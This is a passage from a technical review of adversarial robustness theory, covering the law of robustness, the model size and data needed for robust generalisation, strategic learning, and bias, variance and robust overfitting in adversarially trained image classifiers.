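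They also proved that fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of n^(1/d), however many parameters the model has. As examples fill a bounded region, inputs with conflicting labels get closer together, so a function that fits them all has to become steeper. With 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions the effect is negligible, since n^(1/d) is about 1.004. In ten dimensions, n^(1/d) is 3.0 with 50,000 examples and 4.7 with 5 million.

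In this respect more data make the defender's task harder, but only if the defender fits noise. Wu and colleagues suggest discarding some data or adding artificial dimensions when the sample is very large for its dimension. Bubeck and Sellke observe that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level also avoids their law's conclusion. With plentiful data, stopping there seems a better remedy than discarding examples.

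### Extensions from 2026

The original conjecture set no limit on the weights of a two-layer network, so Bubeck and Sellke's theorem did not settle it. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU neuron bends the network's output along a flat surface in the input space. Bends along different surfaces cannot cancel everywhere, and a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L at a bend. A smooth network with enormous weights must therefore be equivalent to one with moderate weights, so a counting argument like the one above works.

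Shmalo also shows that the number of distinct bends can replace the number of neurons in the bound. Adding neurons that duplicate existing bends or cancel each other out does not loosen the bound, so the parameter count is again only a rough guide to complexity. The conjecture remains open for general activation functions and without the logarithm.

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxed other assumptions. The rate √(nd/p) survives, under conditions on the sample size, when:

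- the inputs concentrate around their average less tightly than isoperimetry requires;
- the data are a mixture of groups that concentrate to different degrees, in which case an average over the groups replaces the worst one;
- the model has several outputs, provided the Lipschitz constants of the outputs are combined suitably;
- each input depends on the one before it, as in a Markov chain.

The extension to dependent data matters for defenders who collect records over time, when successive records resemble each other. However, it requires a stationary process, one whose overall statistics do not change. An opponent who adapts to the defence breaks that condition.

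### What the law does not promise

A large model can satisfy the law and still not be robust, because the law gives only a minimum size. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on *random features* models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. In their setting, adding parameters never made these models robust, but another type of network became robust at about nd parameters.

The law also concerns the training data, and the bump model shows that a smooth fit to those data may be of little use on new cases. The model fits every training label and is smooth everywhere. But in high-dimensional data of the type the theorem covers, a new input almost certainly lies more than a distance of 1 from every training input, where all the bumps are zero, so the model outputs zero for practically every new case.

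More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the law to error on new data. Let the attacker move each input by up to ρ, and let $\hat R$ be the mean squared training error without an attack. For a model with Lipschitz constant L, the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$. The error on new data under attack is at least σ², because no model can predict the noise in new labels. The gap between them is therefore at least

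$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

Suppose that σ² = 0.25, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and that the model fits its training labels exactly. Its training error under attack is at most 0.01, but its error on new data under attack is at least 0.25. For a smoother model, the limit on training error is lower, so the guaranteed gap is larger. A defender therefore cannot judge a defence by its training error under attack. The result does not show that fitting the noise made the predictions worse, because the floor of 0.25 applies to every model. In practice, though, error on new data under attack often rises as training continues, which is called "robust overfitting".

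The parameter count does not appear in this bound, so enlarging the model does not remove the gap. More and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant. Over all smooth functions, this limit is of order n^(1/d), as in Wu and colleagues' result for models of any size. For functions with low error, the limit also depends on ρ.

### The size that robust generalisation can require

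More direct support for large models comes from Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They considered two classes of inputs, A and B, in which every member of A is at least 2ε from every member of B. A perfect defence against changes of up to ε then exists. It compares the distances from an input to the two classes:

$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}$$

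This function is positive near A and negative near B, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε. The hard part is building a network that approximates it.

A ReLU network with about Nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can classify all N training examples correctly under attack if the attacker's limit is less than half of ε. For CIFAR-10 that is again about 154 million weights. But some problems need a network whose size grows exponentially with d to achieve low robust error on new data. This is true even when a flat boundary separates the two classes and the attacker can make only tiny changes. It also holds for any type of model whose Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension grows at most polynomially with its parameter count, which includes ordinary ReLU networks.

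A problem with a flat boundary can require such a large network because the boundary can classify every unaltered input correctly and still pass extremely close to many of them. Inputs from the two classes may lie just on either side of the boundary but far from each other along it. A robust boundary has to bend away from each of these inputs, which can take exponentially many bends in high dimensions.

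If the data occupy a surface of only k dimensions, a network whose size grows exponentially with k is enough, but some problems still require that exponential growth. The theorems do not give the growth rate, which strongly affects the size needed. If each dimension doubled the required size, 10 dimensions would multiply it by about a thousand and 40 dimensions by about a trillion.

Li and colleagues conjecture that robust networks do much worse on new data than on training data because of limited expressive power, not poor training methods. Their theorems show that this could be true but do not prove it, since they concern the hardest problems of each type and photographs may be much easier. The theorems do show that a model can be too small to defend well however many examples it learns from. The number of examples needed for robustness is a separate obstacle. "Plentiful" data may mean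 an enormous amount here, because a network that can represent exponentially many bends still has to learn where they go.

Limits on computing power can raise or lower the required model size. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints*, by Garg, Jha and colleagues, constructs a task in which each input is a message, encoded with an error-correcting code, plus a fixed hidden string. A model that stores the string can subtract it and then correct the attacker's changes. The string is generated from a much shorter seed, which a learner with unlimited computing power could work out and store instead. A learner with realistic computing power cannot work out the seed, so it must store the whole string.

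Garg and colleagues also describe a task in which a model of constant size can resist every attacker with realistic computing power, but resisting an attacker with unlimited computing power requires a far larger model. Both results assume that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptography does. The tasks are artificial, and the researchers leave open whether real problems behave this way. But the second result suggests that a defender who prepares for an attacker with unlimited computing power may use a more complex model than any real attacker makes necessary.

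### When people react to the model

All these results assume that the problem stays fixed while the defender chooses a model. Handina and Mazumdar (2024) drop this assumption in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*. A learner picks one of several classes of models, each containing the one before, and then picks a model θ from that class. The environment, which may be a population of people or another program, picks an action e. The learner tries to minimise a loss f_l(θ, e), while the environment tries to minimise a different loss f_e(θ, e). The learner knows the distribution of the data exactly, so there is no estimation error.

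Play settles at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can reduce its own loss by changing only its own choice. When the environment does not react to the learner, a larger model class can only help, but against an adversary that does react, it can produce an equilibrium where the learner's loss is higher.

Their simplest example involves people who object to a classifier's use of certain protected personal information. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the best classifier that ignores this information is wrong for 10% of people, while one that uses it is always right if people report honestly. But half the population submits random data whenever the classifier uses the information.

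If the learner's class allows use of the protected information, the classifier can only guess for the half of people who submit random data. It gets half of those wrong, for an overall error of 25%. Ignoring the protected information on the same data would raise the error to 30% (half of 10% plus half of 50%), so the learner keeps using it and the objectors keep submitting noise. If the class excludes the information, everyone reports honestly and the error is 10%. With these numbers, the smaller class is better whenever more than 20% of people would object.

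This resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from S to T, through either A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to T take 1 minute for every 100 drivers on them. The roads from A to T and from S to B always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens an instantaneous link from A to B. The fastest route for every driver is now from S to A, across the link to B, and on to T. All 4,000 drivers then use both of the roads that slow with traffic, so each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back alone, since either old route would now take 85 minutes.

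Like the new road, the extra information is worth using given what everyone else has chosen. But making it available changes those choices and leads to a worse result. Removing the information from the model class has the same effect as closing the road.

### A richer regression that does worse

Handina and Mazumdar also give an example in which people act first. A learner predicts an outcome y, a weighted sum of two random inputs. Everyone shifts their reported inputs by the same amount k in the direction that raises predictions, choosing k to maximize the average prediction. The learner then fits a model to the shifted reports. The smaller model class contains weighted sums of the reported inputs with no constant term. The larger class adds one feature, exp(−‖x′‖²), where x′ is the report. This feature is close to 1 for reports near zero and falls quickly toward 0 for reports further away.

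The table gives the learner's mean squared error, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. It follows from their formulas.

| | Error at shift k = 1 | Error at shift k = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Small class | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Larger class | 0.20 | 0.78 |

For either shift, the larger class predicts better. But people choose k = 1 when facing the small class and k of about 3.4 when facing the larger one, so the learner's actual error rises from 0.50 to 0.78 with the larger class. The learner uses the extra feature to lower predictions for reports near zero. To escape this correction, people shift their reports much further, which makes the reports far less useful to the weighted sum. People also lose, since their average prediction falls from 0.50 to about 0.23.

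The outcome depends on what the learner adds. A constant term would let the learner subtract the shift exactly, whatever its size, and reduce the error to zero. The example therefore shows that an addition that improves predictions at every fixed shift may still lead the adversary to choose a more damaging shift, but it does not favour simple models in general.

For a broad class of smooth games with a single equilibrium, Handina and Mazumdar prove that the learner can always gain by giving up some of its models if the equilibrium is not *Pareto optimal*, meaning that some other pair of choices would leave the learner better off and the environment no worse off. They shift the learner's model slightly in a direction that lowers the learner's loss once the environment has responded, then remove from the model class every model the learner would then prefer to switch to.

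The smaller class may be an oddly shaped set of models rather than one with fewer parameters or features. Finding it by this method also requires knowing the environment's loss, which a defender may not know. The paper offers an algorithm that tries several classes and eliminates the worse ones, but it needs repeated play against an opponent who adjusts in a predictable way.

### Which adversaries this covers

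The result does not apply when the learner moves first and anticipates the response. The larger class still contains every model in the smaller one, and each would draw the same response, so the learner can do at least as well with the larger class. In the protected-information example, a learner who could make a binding public promise to ignore that information would get the 10% error without restricting the class. Publishing a classifier is not enough if the learner later refits it to new data. If the refitting converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, where each side's choice is best given the other's.

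It also does not apply to an attacker whose gain is exactly the defender's loss, as in the usual definition of robust error. Handina and Mazumdar note that in such games, if an equilibrium exists, the order of moves does not affect the outcome. A richer class then cannot hurt, provided that data are unlimited and the account of what the attacker can do is correct. The poker experiments, in which a richer model increased exploitability, did not meet the second condition because they left out some of the opponent's options.

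The result covers people whose interests only partly conflict with the learner's, such as borrowers who want a better score or workers who coordinate what they report to a platform. It may also cover many hostile opponents. A spammer wants to make sales rather than cause filtering errors, and pays for every attempt to evade the filter, so both sides might gain from spending less on the contest. The theorem could then apply if the game were smooth enough, but Handina and Mazumdar's examples do not include such an attacker.

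## How many examples a robust classifier needs

A network large enough to resist an attacker must still learn where to place its decision boundaries, and this can take far more training examples than ordinary accuracy does. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given level of error is its *sample complexity*. In simple mathematical models, resisting an attacker may leave sample complexity unchanged or make it grow exponentially, depending on the data.

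### Two clouds of points

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem with two classes, labelled 1 and −1 and equally common. An input with label y consists of d numbers:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g$$

Here θ is a fixed vector unknown to the learner, g is standard normal noise, and σ is the noise level. The length of θ is √d, so its entries typically have magnitude about 1. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). When d is large, a single coordinate then gives very little information about the class, but all the coordinates together are enough to identify it almost perfectly.

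One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner takes w = yx as its weights and classifies a new input by the sign of its weighted sum. In that sum, the terms that come only from θ all have the same sign and total d in size. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about σ²√d. If σ² is a small enough multiple of √d, the noise rarely changes the sign of the sum.

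If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in the 100-weight rule. After one example the weights are mostly noise of size σ, so the damage is about 0.8εσd, which exceeds the signal d once σ is large. Averaging n examples cuts the noise in each weight to σ/√n. To keep the damage below the signal, n must be at least of the order of ε²σ², which is of the order of ε²√d, so doubling ε quadruples the number of examples needed.

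Schmidt and colleagues prove that about this many examples are enough when ε is at most 1/4, and that one example is enough when ε is below d^(−1/4)/4. With 10,000 coordinates, ε = 1/4 and σ of at most 0.31, their proof guarantees a robust error of at most 1% from 400 examples, but this bound is conservative. The table gives a direct calculation for the averaging rule with much more noise and a stronger attack (d = 10,000, σ = 6, ε = 0.5, and every entry of θ equal to 1).

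| Training examples | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 80% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 14% |
| 15 | under 0.01% | 1% |
| 20 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |

A defender who knew θ would make almost no errors under this attack, so the failures in the first rows are due entirely to a lack of data. With a million coordinates and σ = 19 (the same multiple of d^(1/4)), one example still gives an ordinary error of 0.3%, but the averaging rule needs about 90 to reach a robust error of 1%.

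### A bound for every learner

Other learning methods cannot do much better than averaging. Suppose that the entries of θ are themselves draws from a standard normal distribution. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learner then has an expected robust error of almost one half if n is below a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

This holds for any type of model and any amount of computing power.

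The proof considers what the training data reveal about θ. Given n examples, the best estimate of θ is

$$m = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z$$

where z̄ is the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. As far as anyone can tell from the data, new inputs from the two classes come from clouds of the same shape centred at m and −m. If no entry of m is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract m from every input in one class and add it to every input in the other. Both clouds are then centred at zero and look identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. With few examples and a lot of noise, the entries of m are small enough for this to work. The logarithm appears because the attack needs even the largest of the d entries to be within the limit.

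The constants in this bound are loose. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.6d^(1/4), as in the table, the bound requires less than one example until d reaches about 1.6 million. It shows how the requirement grows, but not how many examples a problem of ordinary size needs.

The attack in the proof uses one fixed shift for each class, which the attacker can compute from the training data without knowing the classifier, so keeping the model secret would not stop it. Making the model simpler would not help either, since a linear rule is already close to the best possible. The difficulty is a lack of information about θ, which a defender can overcome only with more data or outside knowledge.

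### Structure in place of data

Schmidt and colleagues also describe a problem in which one piece of knowledge removes the gap. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. Each class has an ideal list, the exact opposite of the other class's, and each number in an input matches the ideal for its class with probability 1/2 + τ. When d is 10,000 and the numbers match 62% of the time, one labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

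Under attack, linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when τ is proportional to d^(−1/4) and the attacker's limit is of similar size. If the limit exceeds 3τ (0.37 in the numerical case), no linear classifier can have a robust error below one sixth, however much data it learns from.

The remedy is to round each coordinate before classifying, to 1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too. Rounding makes the classifier more complex but adds no variance, because it has no parameters to estimate. This defence works because the designer knows that each coordinate of a genuine input is either 1 or −1.

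Structure can also replace data when there is no attacker. Convolutional networks, for example, need far fewer examples than fully connected ones. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, explain this with a simple task. Each input has d entries, all zero except one, which is in a random position and equals the label. A fully connected network under standard training can use only the inner products between inputs. If a new input's nonzero entry is in a position not seen in training, its inner products with the training inputs are all zero and the network must guess. With fewer than d/2 examples, it is therefore wrong more than a quarter of the time. A convolutional network avoids this because what its shared filter learns at one position applies at the others.

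### Experiments from 2018

Schmidt and colleagues tested how training-set size affects accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They trained convolutional networks on subsets of increasing size, with and without adversarial training, and recorded the best accuracy any network achieved at each attack strength. On all three datasets, networks needed considerably more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. On SVHN, the largest of the three, accuracy without an attack levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

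On MNIST, the easiest case, an adversarially trained network classified about 90% of test digits correctly under attack, only slightly below its accuracy on the training digits. On CIFAR-10, a network classified almost all training images correctly under attack but only 47% of test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. The 47% was the best published robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at the time, and later methods have improved on it, partly by using unlabelled or synthetic images.

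The pixels in MNIST are nearly all black or white, so the digits resemble the two-valued problem. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their network with a fixed thresholding layer, which let it become robust with far fewer training images. The modified network came close to the best results of the time against moderately strong attacks, even without adversarial training. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so the change reduced the range of functions the network could represent. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

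### "No Free Robustness"

In the Gaussian problem, the attacker raises the number of examples by a factor of about √d. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that the increase can be exponential. For any number of training examples n, they construct a family of two-class problems with these properties:

- every problem in the family has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
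- a simple learner always finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy;
- every learner has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the problems in the family and over training sets.

Each input has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 are strong features, each 1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary function φ assigns a label to every combination of strong features, and each possible φ gives a different problem in the family. The last coordinate is a faint feature, equal to the label times a tiny number δ.

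The sign of the faint feature gives the label, so ordinary accuracy is trivial to achieve. But an attacker who can move an input by δ can set the faint feature to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to use the strong features, which survive any change smaller than 1, and this requires learning φ. Because φ is arbitrary, the labels of the combinations in the training data give no information about the labels of other combinations, so any learner does no better than random guessing on a new one.

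For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction needs only 23 coordinates. The 22 strong features have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training data cover at most 1.2% of them. A learner that memorised every combination it saw would need about 16 million examples to reach 99% robust accuracy, and each extra strong feature would double that number.

Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough. Suppose that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and that some classifier withstands shifts of up to δ in every coordinate. With at least

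$$37\,\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^{d}$$

examples, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example achieves an average robust accuracy of at least 99% against shifts of up to δ/2. (The notation ⌈1/δ⌉ means 1/δ rounded up.) The proof divides the space into boxes with sides of length δ. Inputs from different classes must be at least 2δ apart, so a new input that shares a box with a training example is safe, and with this much data nearly all new inputs do. For δ = 0.5, the formula gives about 38,000 examples in 10 dimensions and 39 million in 20.

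The nearest-neighbour classifier is about as flexible as a model can be, since it can fit any labelling of distinct training points. It succeeds here because the data fill the space.

### Training-set size and certified accuracy

Prach and Lampert then measured how much extra data helps on real images, using networks whose design keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. The *certified robust accuracy* is the share of images for which such a network scores the correct class far enough above the others to rule out a successful attack of the permitted size. Unlike a test with a weak attack, it cannot overstate robustness. Prach and Lampert mostly considered changes to an image with a total length of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

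In one experiment, classifiers were trained on parts of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more passes over the smaller sets so that total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy, which reached about 62% with all 50,000 images. If the trend continued, reaching 92% would take six more doublings, or 3.2 million images. This estimate is probably optimistic, because on MNIST the gains shrank as accuracy approached 100%. Training for longer on the same images helped less than adding images, with diminishing returns.

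With enough training, convolutional and fully connected networks reached very similar certified accuracy. Convolutional structure, which greatly reduces the data needed for ordinary image classification, apparently did little for robustness in these experiments. Built-in knowledge seems to help against an attacker only if it concerns something the attacker cannot undo, as the thresholds on MNIST did.

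The networks could fit the training data closely despite the limits on their design. Without the usual random crops and flips, a fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even for changes of length 1, about seven times the standard limit, but it did much worse on test images. In another experiment, Prach and Lampert trained one design with two settings of the loss function. One setting gave 93.2% ordinary accuracy and no certified accuracy, while the other gave 76.8% ordinary and 61.7% certified accuracy. The same design could therefore generalise well ordinarily or fairly well robustly, but neither setting achieved both.

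Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, although they expect larger models to help with a few orders of magnitude more data. The conjecture by Li, Jin and colleagues about expressive power could still be true, because a network can be large enough to fit its training images robustly but far too small to classify new ones robustly. But if a network already fits all its training data, those data alone do little to determine how it should use extra capacity.

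### Learning from a class of limited capacity

A different approach is to fix a class of models and ask how many examples a learner needs, whatever the data distribution. Without an attacker, the answer depends on the capacity of the class, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. If the VC dimension is finite, choosing the model with the lowest training error works, given enough data.

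In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) showed that the same procedure can fail under attack even when the VC dimension is 1. Their basic construction uses widely separated points that all have the label 1. Every model labels these points correctly but mislabels altered versions of some of them, and no two models share an error. A learner can check which models are robust on its training points, but it cannot tell which of those models are robust on the rest. Montasser and colleagues combined such constructions into a single class of VC dimension 1. No learner that must choose a model from this class can learn it robustly, however many examples it has.

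In the basic construction, no two models err at the same place, so a majority vote of any three is correct everywhere, although the vote may not belong to the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that some method of this kind works for every class of finite VC dimension and every rule about what the attacker may change. However, the number of examples their guarantee requires could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* still described the known bounds as exponential in February 2025.

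Two papers from 2026 removed the exponential. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, draws many random samples from the training data, trains a model robustly on each, and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use a similar vote in which each model trains on a random half or so of the examples. Suppose that the class has VC dimension v and contains a model with no robust error. To get a robust error of at most η with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of examples a learner needs is at most of the order of

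$$\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

This matches the best possible guarantee for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a similar match when no model in the class is perfect, with η² in place of η.

Their proof leaves out each example in turn and counts how often a vote of models trained on the others makes a robust error on it. For each such error, they fix one altered input that fools the vote. A model trained on an example classifies its altered input correctly, so a model can be wrong on many of these inputs only if its random half of the data omitted all the corresponding examples. That is extremely unlikely for any particular set of examples, and a finite VC dimension limits how many patterns of error the models can produce. At most 60v of the examples can therefore produce such errors. For a class with v = 10, a training set of 60,000 examples guarantees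 an expected robust error of at most about 1%.

Voting works by reducing a kind of variance. Each robustly trained model may fail on some altered version of a new input, but which version fools it depends on the training sample. To defeat the vote, an attacker must find one altered input that fools half the models at once, instead of one that fools a single model.

The vote may need many models. Montasser proves that for some classes of VC dimension v, a learner that uses robust training as its basic step must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, which is 2,047 times when v = 10. With fewer runs, the robust error can exceed 20% with probability at least one third, however many examples the learner has. Linear classifiers and many other natural classes need far fewer runs.

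### Why the results do not conflict

The VC guarantee that resisting an attacker takes no more examples than ordinary learning covers the least favourable distribution, so it doesn't contradict the results for Gaussian data and in "No Free Robustness". Linear classifiers with d weights have a VC dimension of d, so in the worst case they need a number of examples proportional to d, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian clouds are exceptionally easy for ordinary learning, which needs only one example. An attacker raises the number to about √d, which is still below d.

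In Prach and Lampert's problem, a class that contains every possible robust classifier has a VC dimension of 2^(d−1), or about 4.2 million with 23 coordinates. Learning from that class takes millions of examples even without an attack. An ordinary learner needs far fewer because it can use the faint feature, which takes almost no learning, but a defender cannot rely on that feature under attack. An attacker can therefore increase the need for data by forcing the defender to use a richer class of models, even though the attack does not make any given class harder to learn in the worst case.

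A stronger attacker can also make learning easier, though not in a useful way. Montasser and colleagues consider an attacker who can turn any input into any other. The best possible classifier then gives every input the same label. If one label is always correct, a single example is enough to learn which, even if the hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension.

It is unclear how much of this theory applies to neural networks. Adversarial training only approximates the robust training that the theorems assume, and a network's VC dimension can be far larger than the number of training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote of adversarially trained networks would generalise better in practice.

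### Worst cases and real images

Xiong and colleagues observe in their survey that most theory about data and robustness assumes simple artificial distributions that are unrealistic for real data. Schmidt and colleagues mention two reasons their lower bound could fail to hold for real images. The noise may be much smaller than in the Gaussian model, or an algorithm may work well for the values of θ that occur in practice while failing for most others, which amounts to having prior knowledge.

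*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs classes of models for which requiring robustness to every permitted change raises the number of examples needed by a factor of order log(1/ρ), where ρ is a small number chosen in advance. The extra examples are unnecessary if the defender accepts that a share ρ of the possible changes may fool the model. This is reasonable when changes to inputs occur at random, but an attacker who searches will look for the changes that still fool the model.

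Prach and Lampert checked whether CIFAR-10 resembles their construction. They split the images into 3,072 *principal components*, which are patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images they account for. The components after the first 512 contain only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network given only these components classified 85% of test images correctly. Like the faint feature, they are informative but easy for an attacker to overwrite. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variation, and networks could fit the training images with them, but an ordinary network reached only 43% on test images. When Prach and Lampert kept both groups and removed the components between them, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%.

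The resemblance depends on removing the middle components. When all of the first 512 components were kept, ordinary accuracy was 91% and certified accuracy was 61%, almost the same as with the full images. In the construction, the strong features are useless on new combinations, but in CIFAR-10 the stronger patterns as a whole carry a good deal of information that networks can learn and an attacker cannot easily erase.

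The distances between images also suggest that CIFAR-10 is far from the worst case. Prach and Lampert estimate that the images vary in about 28 independent ways, based on how quickly the nearest training image gets closer as the training set grows. At that rate, it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1. Networks reach a certified accuracy of 62% with 50,000 images, so they must be using regularities that a comparison with the nearest example misses.

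## Overfitting and variance measured in adversarially trained networks

In large neural networks trained without an attacker, variance often doesn't keep growing as the model becomes more flexible. The argument against complex defences depends on variance continuing to grow. If it also stopped growing under attack, a defender with few examples would have little reason to prefer a small model.

### Double descent

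Hassani and Javanmard (2022) describe *double descent* in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*. As a model grows, its test error first follows the classical U-shaped curve, then falls again past a certain size, often reaching its lowest value in the largest models. The name goes back to a 2019 paper by Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal.

The peak between the two descents lies near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. Linear regression with m weights, n examples and uncorrelated inputs shows why. On new inputs, the variance is approximately

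$$\sigma^2\,\frac{m/n}{1-m/n}\quad (m<n),\qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{m/n-1}\quad (m>n)$$

where σ² is the noise variance and, when m exceeds n, the learner again picks the perfect fit with the smallest weights. With σ² = 1, the variance is 1 when there are half as many weights as examples, 9 when the ratio is 0.9, 10 when it is 1.1, and 0.1 when it is 11. At the threshold only one setting of the weights fits the data, noise included, and it usually involves very large weights. With more weights, the smallest perfect fit responds much less to the noise.

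Bias, by contrast, grows with model size above the threshold. It equals r²(1 − n/m), where r² is the sum of the squared true weights, because the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined and the learner sets those to zero. In linear models the best size is therefore still below the threshold, as Hassani and Javanmard note, but in many neural networks the error falls lower in the second descent than in the first.

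### Bias and variance under attack

Yu and colleagues measured both quantities in networks trained against attacks. Let T be a training set and $f_T$ the resulting network, whose output is a list of class probabilities. Let y be the correct answer in the same form, with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and let $\delta_T$ be the most damaging permitted change to x against that particular network. If $\bar f$ is the average of $f_T(x+\delta_T)$ over training sets, the expected squared error under attack is

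$$\mathbb{E}\big\|y-f_T(x+\delta_T)\big\|^2=\mathbb{E}\big\|y-\bar f\big\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big\|f_T(x+\delta_T)-\bar f\big\|^2$$

The terms on the right are the adversarial bias and the adversarial variance. There is no separate noise term, so mislabelled test images count towards the bias.

Yu and colleagues estimated the variance by splitting the training images at random into two halves, training a network on each half, and attacking each network separately on the test images. For each test image, half the squared distance between the two outputs estimates the variance. They averaged this estimate over images and repeated splits, then subtracted the result from the average squared error to get the bias. Each network was trained on only half the images, so the CIFAR-10 estimates are for training sets of 25,000.

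Their main measurements used unaltered test images. They let the training attack change each pixel by up to ε and raised ε from 0 to 20/255. Bias increased steadily with ε and always contributed more to the error than variance did. Variance rose, peaked near the point where the network could no longer fit its training images under attack, and then fell. They defined that point as the smallest ε with a robust training error above 2%. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, on ten ImageNet classes, and with attacks that limited the total length of the change to the image.

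When Yu and colleagues also attacked the test images strongly, both bias and variance fell as the training attack got stronger. Variance remained small compared with bias at every attack strength, so bias accounts for most of the gap between robust error on training images and on new ones. This is surprising because a model that fits its training data almost perfectly and then fails on new data usually has high variance. Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a strong implicit regulariser, steering networks towards a restricted set of functions.

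But a defender whose model has high bias may still have too little data. In the linear example, the bias above the threshold disappears once n reaches m. Networks trained on different small samples can likewise all miss the same rare pattern, and that shared error counts as bias. Yu and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images reduced bias as well as variance, which fits this reading.

They also varied the width of a 28-layer network from 1 to 20 times its basic size, with ε fixed at 8/255. At 4 times the basic width or more, the network could fit its training images under attack. On unaltered test images, variance rose up to that width and then changed little, while bias kept falling, though only slightly at large widths, so further widening brought a small gain. In their introduction, they instead write that width reduces variance but not bias, which does not match these results.

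A popular explanation of why robust networks generalise badly resembles the classical argument. Adversarial training in effect draws a small box around each training point, and a boundary that avoids every box must be jagged, so it depends heavily on which points are in the sample. Yu and colleagues tested this on 20 training points in a square, with the two classes separated by a diagonal gap. Variance kept rising as the boxes grew. In a 20-dimensional version, variance rose and then fell, as it had for photographs, so the two-dimensional case seems to be a poor guide to image classifiers.

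### Robust overfitting

Training for longer harms a network much more than widening it does. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against attacks on four image collections and tracked robust error on the test images. The table compares the lowest robust error at any point in training with the average over the last five epochs (passes through the training data).

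| Images | Pixel-shift attack: best | Pixel-shift attack: final | Limited-length attack: best | Limited-length attack: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Rice and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, reducing the step size at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error against pixel shifts reached its minimum shortly after epoch 100 and then rose, while robust training error kept falling. They named this *robust overfitting*. Changing the step size more gradually did not prevent it. For ImageNet, they continued training published models.

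Ordinary test error can fail to reveal overfitting in adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 it fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, between the checkpoint most robust to pixel shifts and the end of training, so a defender who monitored only this error would have concluded that further training was helping.

Rice and colleagues then varied the network's width. As width increased, the robust error at the end of training showed double descent, and the best robust error reached during training kept falling. At every width, though, the final network was significantly worse than the best checkpoint. Extra width and extra training time can both be seen as adding complexity, but they had opposite effects.

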